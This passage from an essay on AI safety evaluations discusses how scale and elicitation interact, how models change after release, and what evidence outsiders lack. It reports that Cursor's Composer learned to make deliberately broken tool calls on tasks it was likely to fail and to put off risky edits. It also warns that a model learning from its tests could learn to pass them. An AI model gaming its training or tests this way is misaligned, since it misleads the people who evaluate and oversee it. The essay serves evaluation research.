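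In their separate paper on emergence, Wei and colleagues count a technique as an emergent ability if it helps only models above a certain size. Under that definition, the jump in PaLM's maths scores was a gain from both scale and elicitation. A tester who had to record only one of these causes would leave out part of the explanation.

The size at which a technique starts to work can also change. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) found that fine-tuning could give much smaller models step-by-step reasoning in a limited range of subjects, so the apparent size threshold was partly due to relying on prompting. The prompt writer's skill matters too. Two of the chain-of-thought researchers failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but with a third researcher's prompt, the model did the task perfectly.

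### Interactions in newer models

More recent models show the same pattern on some tasks. When AISI and Irregular gave hacking agents larger token budgets, older models improved too, but less than newer ones. AISI could not precisely separate the scaffolding's contribution from the model's.

McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive models from each of two companies, using the same scaffolding and budgets. On FrontierMath, the oldest model from each company stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later models generally kept improving as budgets grew. On HealthBench, larger budgets helped both old and new models only slightly.

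The interaction can also favour small models. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, larger models gain more from each extra token on harder, longer tasks, while smaller models gain more on easier ones. The paper estimates that a developer can make up for a tenfold cut in training computation by using roughly 25 times as much to run the model. An attacker with a smaller model might therefore reach the same score by spending more to run it.

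An ability that appears only in the larger model may not come from the model's size. Goemans and colleagues note that giving earlier models more computing time was not very effective until developers used reinforcement learning to train them to benefit from it. To isolate the effect of scale, investigators would need two models with the same design and post-training but different amounts of pretraining, and a commercial model and its successor usually differ in several ways.

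The result also depends on the choice of comparison model. Investigators who replaced the old model in the worked example with an even weaker one would probably get a different interaction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds a similar problem in estimates of how much training methods have improved. Some methods help more at larger scales, so progress can look enormous or nonexistent depending on which older method is used for comparison.

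### When an ability is visible and what caused it

The four-step argument is about what a test could have found on the day of testing. In the worked example, the new model's weights did not change between that day and the later test, when a new technique raised its score to 70%. A tester who already had the technique would therefore have seen the same result on the first day. The argument still holds as a claim about when an ability becomes visible.

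The claim is weaker as an explanation of what caused the surprise. Suppose the dangerous level is 60%, the old model reaches only 15% with the new technique, and the new model reaches only 40% with the old one. Reaching the dangerous level then requires both the larger training run and the better technique. Scaling therefore contributed to the surprise, even though the testers examined the finished model on the right task.

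A defender of the argument could fairly reply that it was only meant to show which part of the testing failed. Knowing this is useful, since better elicitation would have caught the problem, but the cause also matters for the next round of tests. A developer might have tried the technique on the old model, gained 5 points and decided it wasn't worth the effort. If the developer had then doubled that gain to set a cautious safety margin for the new model, it would have projected a score of 50% and treated the model as safe.

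Developers should therefore keep a list of techniques that did little for earlier models and try them again on each new one. This would catch cases like chain-of-thought prompting, where the technique already exists but older models are too weak to benefit from it.

### Models that change after release

Everything so far assumes that the weights stay fixed after testing. If they keep changing, a model can gain an ability it did not have when it was tested, and better elicitation during the test could not have revealed that ability.

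Some companies already update released models very often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, updates its Composer model. The company collects users' responses, uses them to adjust all the model's weights, and releases the new version if a set of tests shows no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. At that pace, a company that tested for dangerous abilities every three months would test about one version in 430.

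The regression tests can show that a version has got worse at coding, but they will reveal a new dangerous ability only if they include tasks that require it. Frequent updates can also change a model's behaviour unintentionally. Composer learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded those examples and so never penalised them. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer had also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

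Developers still update most large models in separate releases. AIGI, an AI governance research group at Oxford, noted in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) that continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as people use it, had not yet reached frontier models at scale. One obstacle is that networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, and AIGI points out that a model could lose its safety training in the same way.

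AIGI describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gradually gets better at exploiting them. It also learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often. After six months, the original test results no longer describe the model, even though nobody has attacked it or planned a new version.

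A system's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that this can happen when its memory, workflows or rules for using tools change, and recommends testing each update in the configuration that people will use. Like a cleverer prompt, a new memory or tool affects elicitation rather than the weights, so a surprise it causes is easier to repair. As AIGI notes, a developer can delete a harmful document from a model's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights.

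### Deciding which changes need a new test

Each material change needs a new test, and the developer has to decide which changes are material. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other physical AI systems, suggests targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation when core behaviour or physical authority changes. For a language model, a material change might be any update, including new tools or new weights, that could plausibly bring a dangerous ability closer to its threshold.

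Small updates can add up to a large change even if none of them looks significant. Suppose each update adds 0.2 points to a model's score on a dangerous-capability test, and the developer orders a full test whenever a version scores more than 5 points above the previous one. With an update every five hours, the score would rise by about 29 points in a month without the rule ever requiring a full test. If the developer instead compared each version with the last fully tested one, the rule would require a full test after 26 updates, or about five and a half days.

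AIGI calls such a limit a drift bound, and says that no mature version exists yet. One difficulty is that, for scores near 50%, the developer would need about 770 attempts on each version to distinguish a difference of 5 percentage points from chance. If the model learns from its tests, constant testing could also teach it to pass them without making it safer.

A successful update doesn't show that the old safety results still hold. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, examines when an earlier safety claim still applies to a changed system. It finds little direct evidence that developers can automate this decision for systems that update continuously. Developers should use different tests to choose an update and to check its safety, because the top score among many versions, as among many prompts, is probably due in part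 to luck.

### Evidence that outsiders usually lack

A developer can run all three experiments if it has kept the tested snapshot, the released version, the predecessor and the exact test settings. Outsiders often have only API access to the current model. They can try a new technique on it, but without the old snapshot they cannot tell how much the model improved between testing and release.

They may also lose access to the predecessor. In October 2026, Huxiu's *国庆黄金周AI巨头动态* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 was due to be retired after October 15. Once a company withdraws a model whose weights are private, outsiders cannot try a new technique on it and compare the results with the new model's unless the company gives them access.

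Organisations also do not consistently report the limits they set on tokens, turns, time and cost in tests, according to AISI. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If a company had published the 5% result without the token budget, an outsider who later got 30% could not tell whether a better technique, a larger budget or a changed model caused the increase.

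When a model changes without getting a new name, the test date can help identify which version was tested, but *Frontier Lag* found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers it examined gave that date. It also cites an index of how openly AI developers share information about their models, on which the average score fell from 58 to 40.

Even a precise model name can cover more than one version. AISI tested two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, and in 3 of 10 attempts the newer one completed the industrial control simulation that the earlier one had failed. Someone who knew only the model's name might have attributed the improvement to better elicitation rather than the change of snapshot.

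Developers could make these investigations possible by archiving each tested version with its settings and logging every later change to the weights, prompts and tools. An auditor could run the experiments on the company's computers, so the developer would not have to publish the weights. Outsiders who cannot run these experiments may be able to show that a test result was too low, but they will usually have to rely on the developer to explain why.
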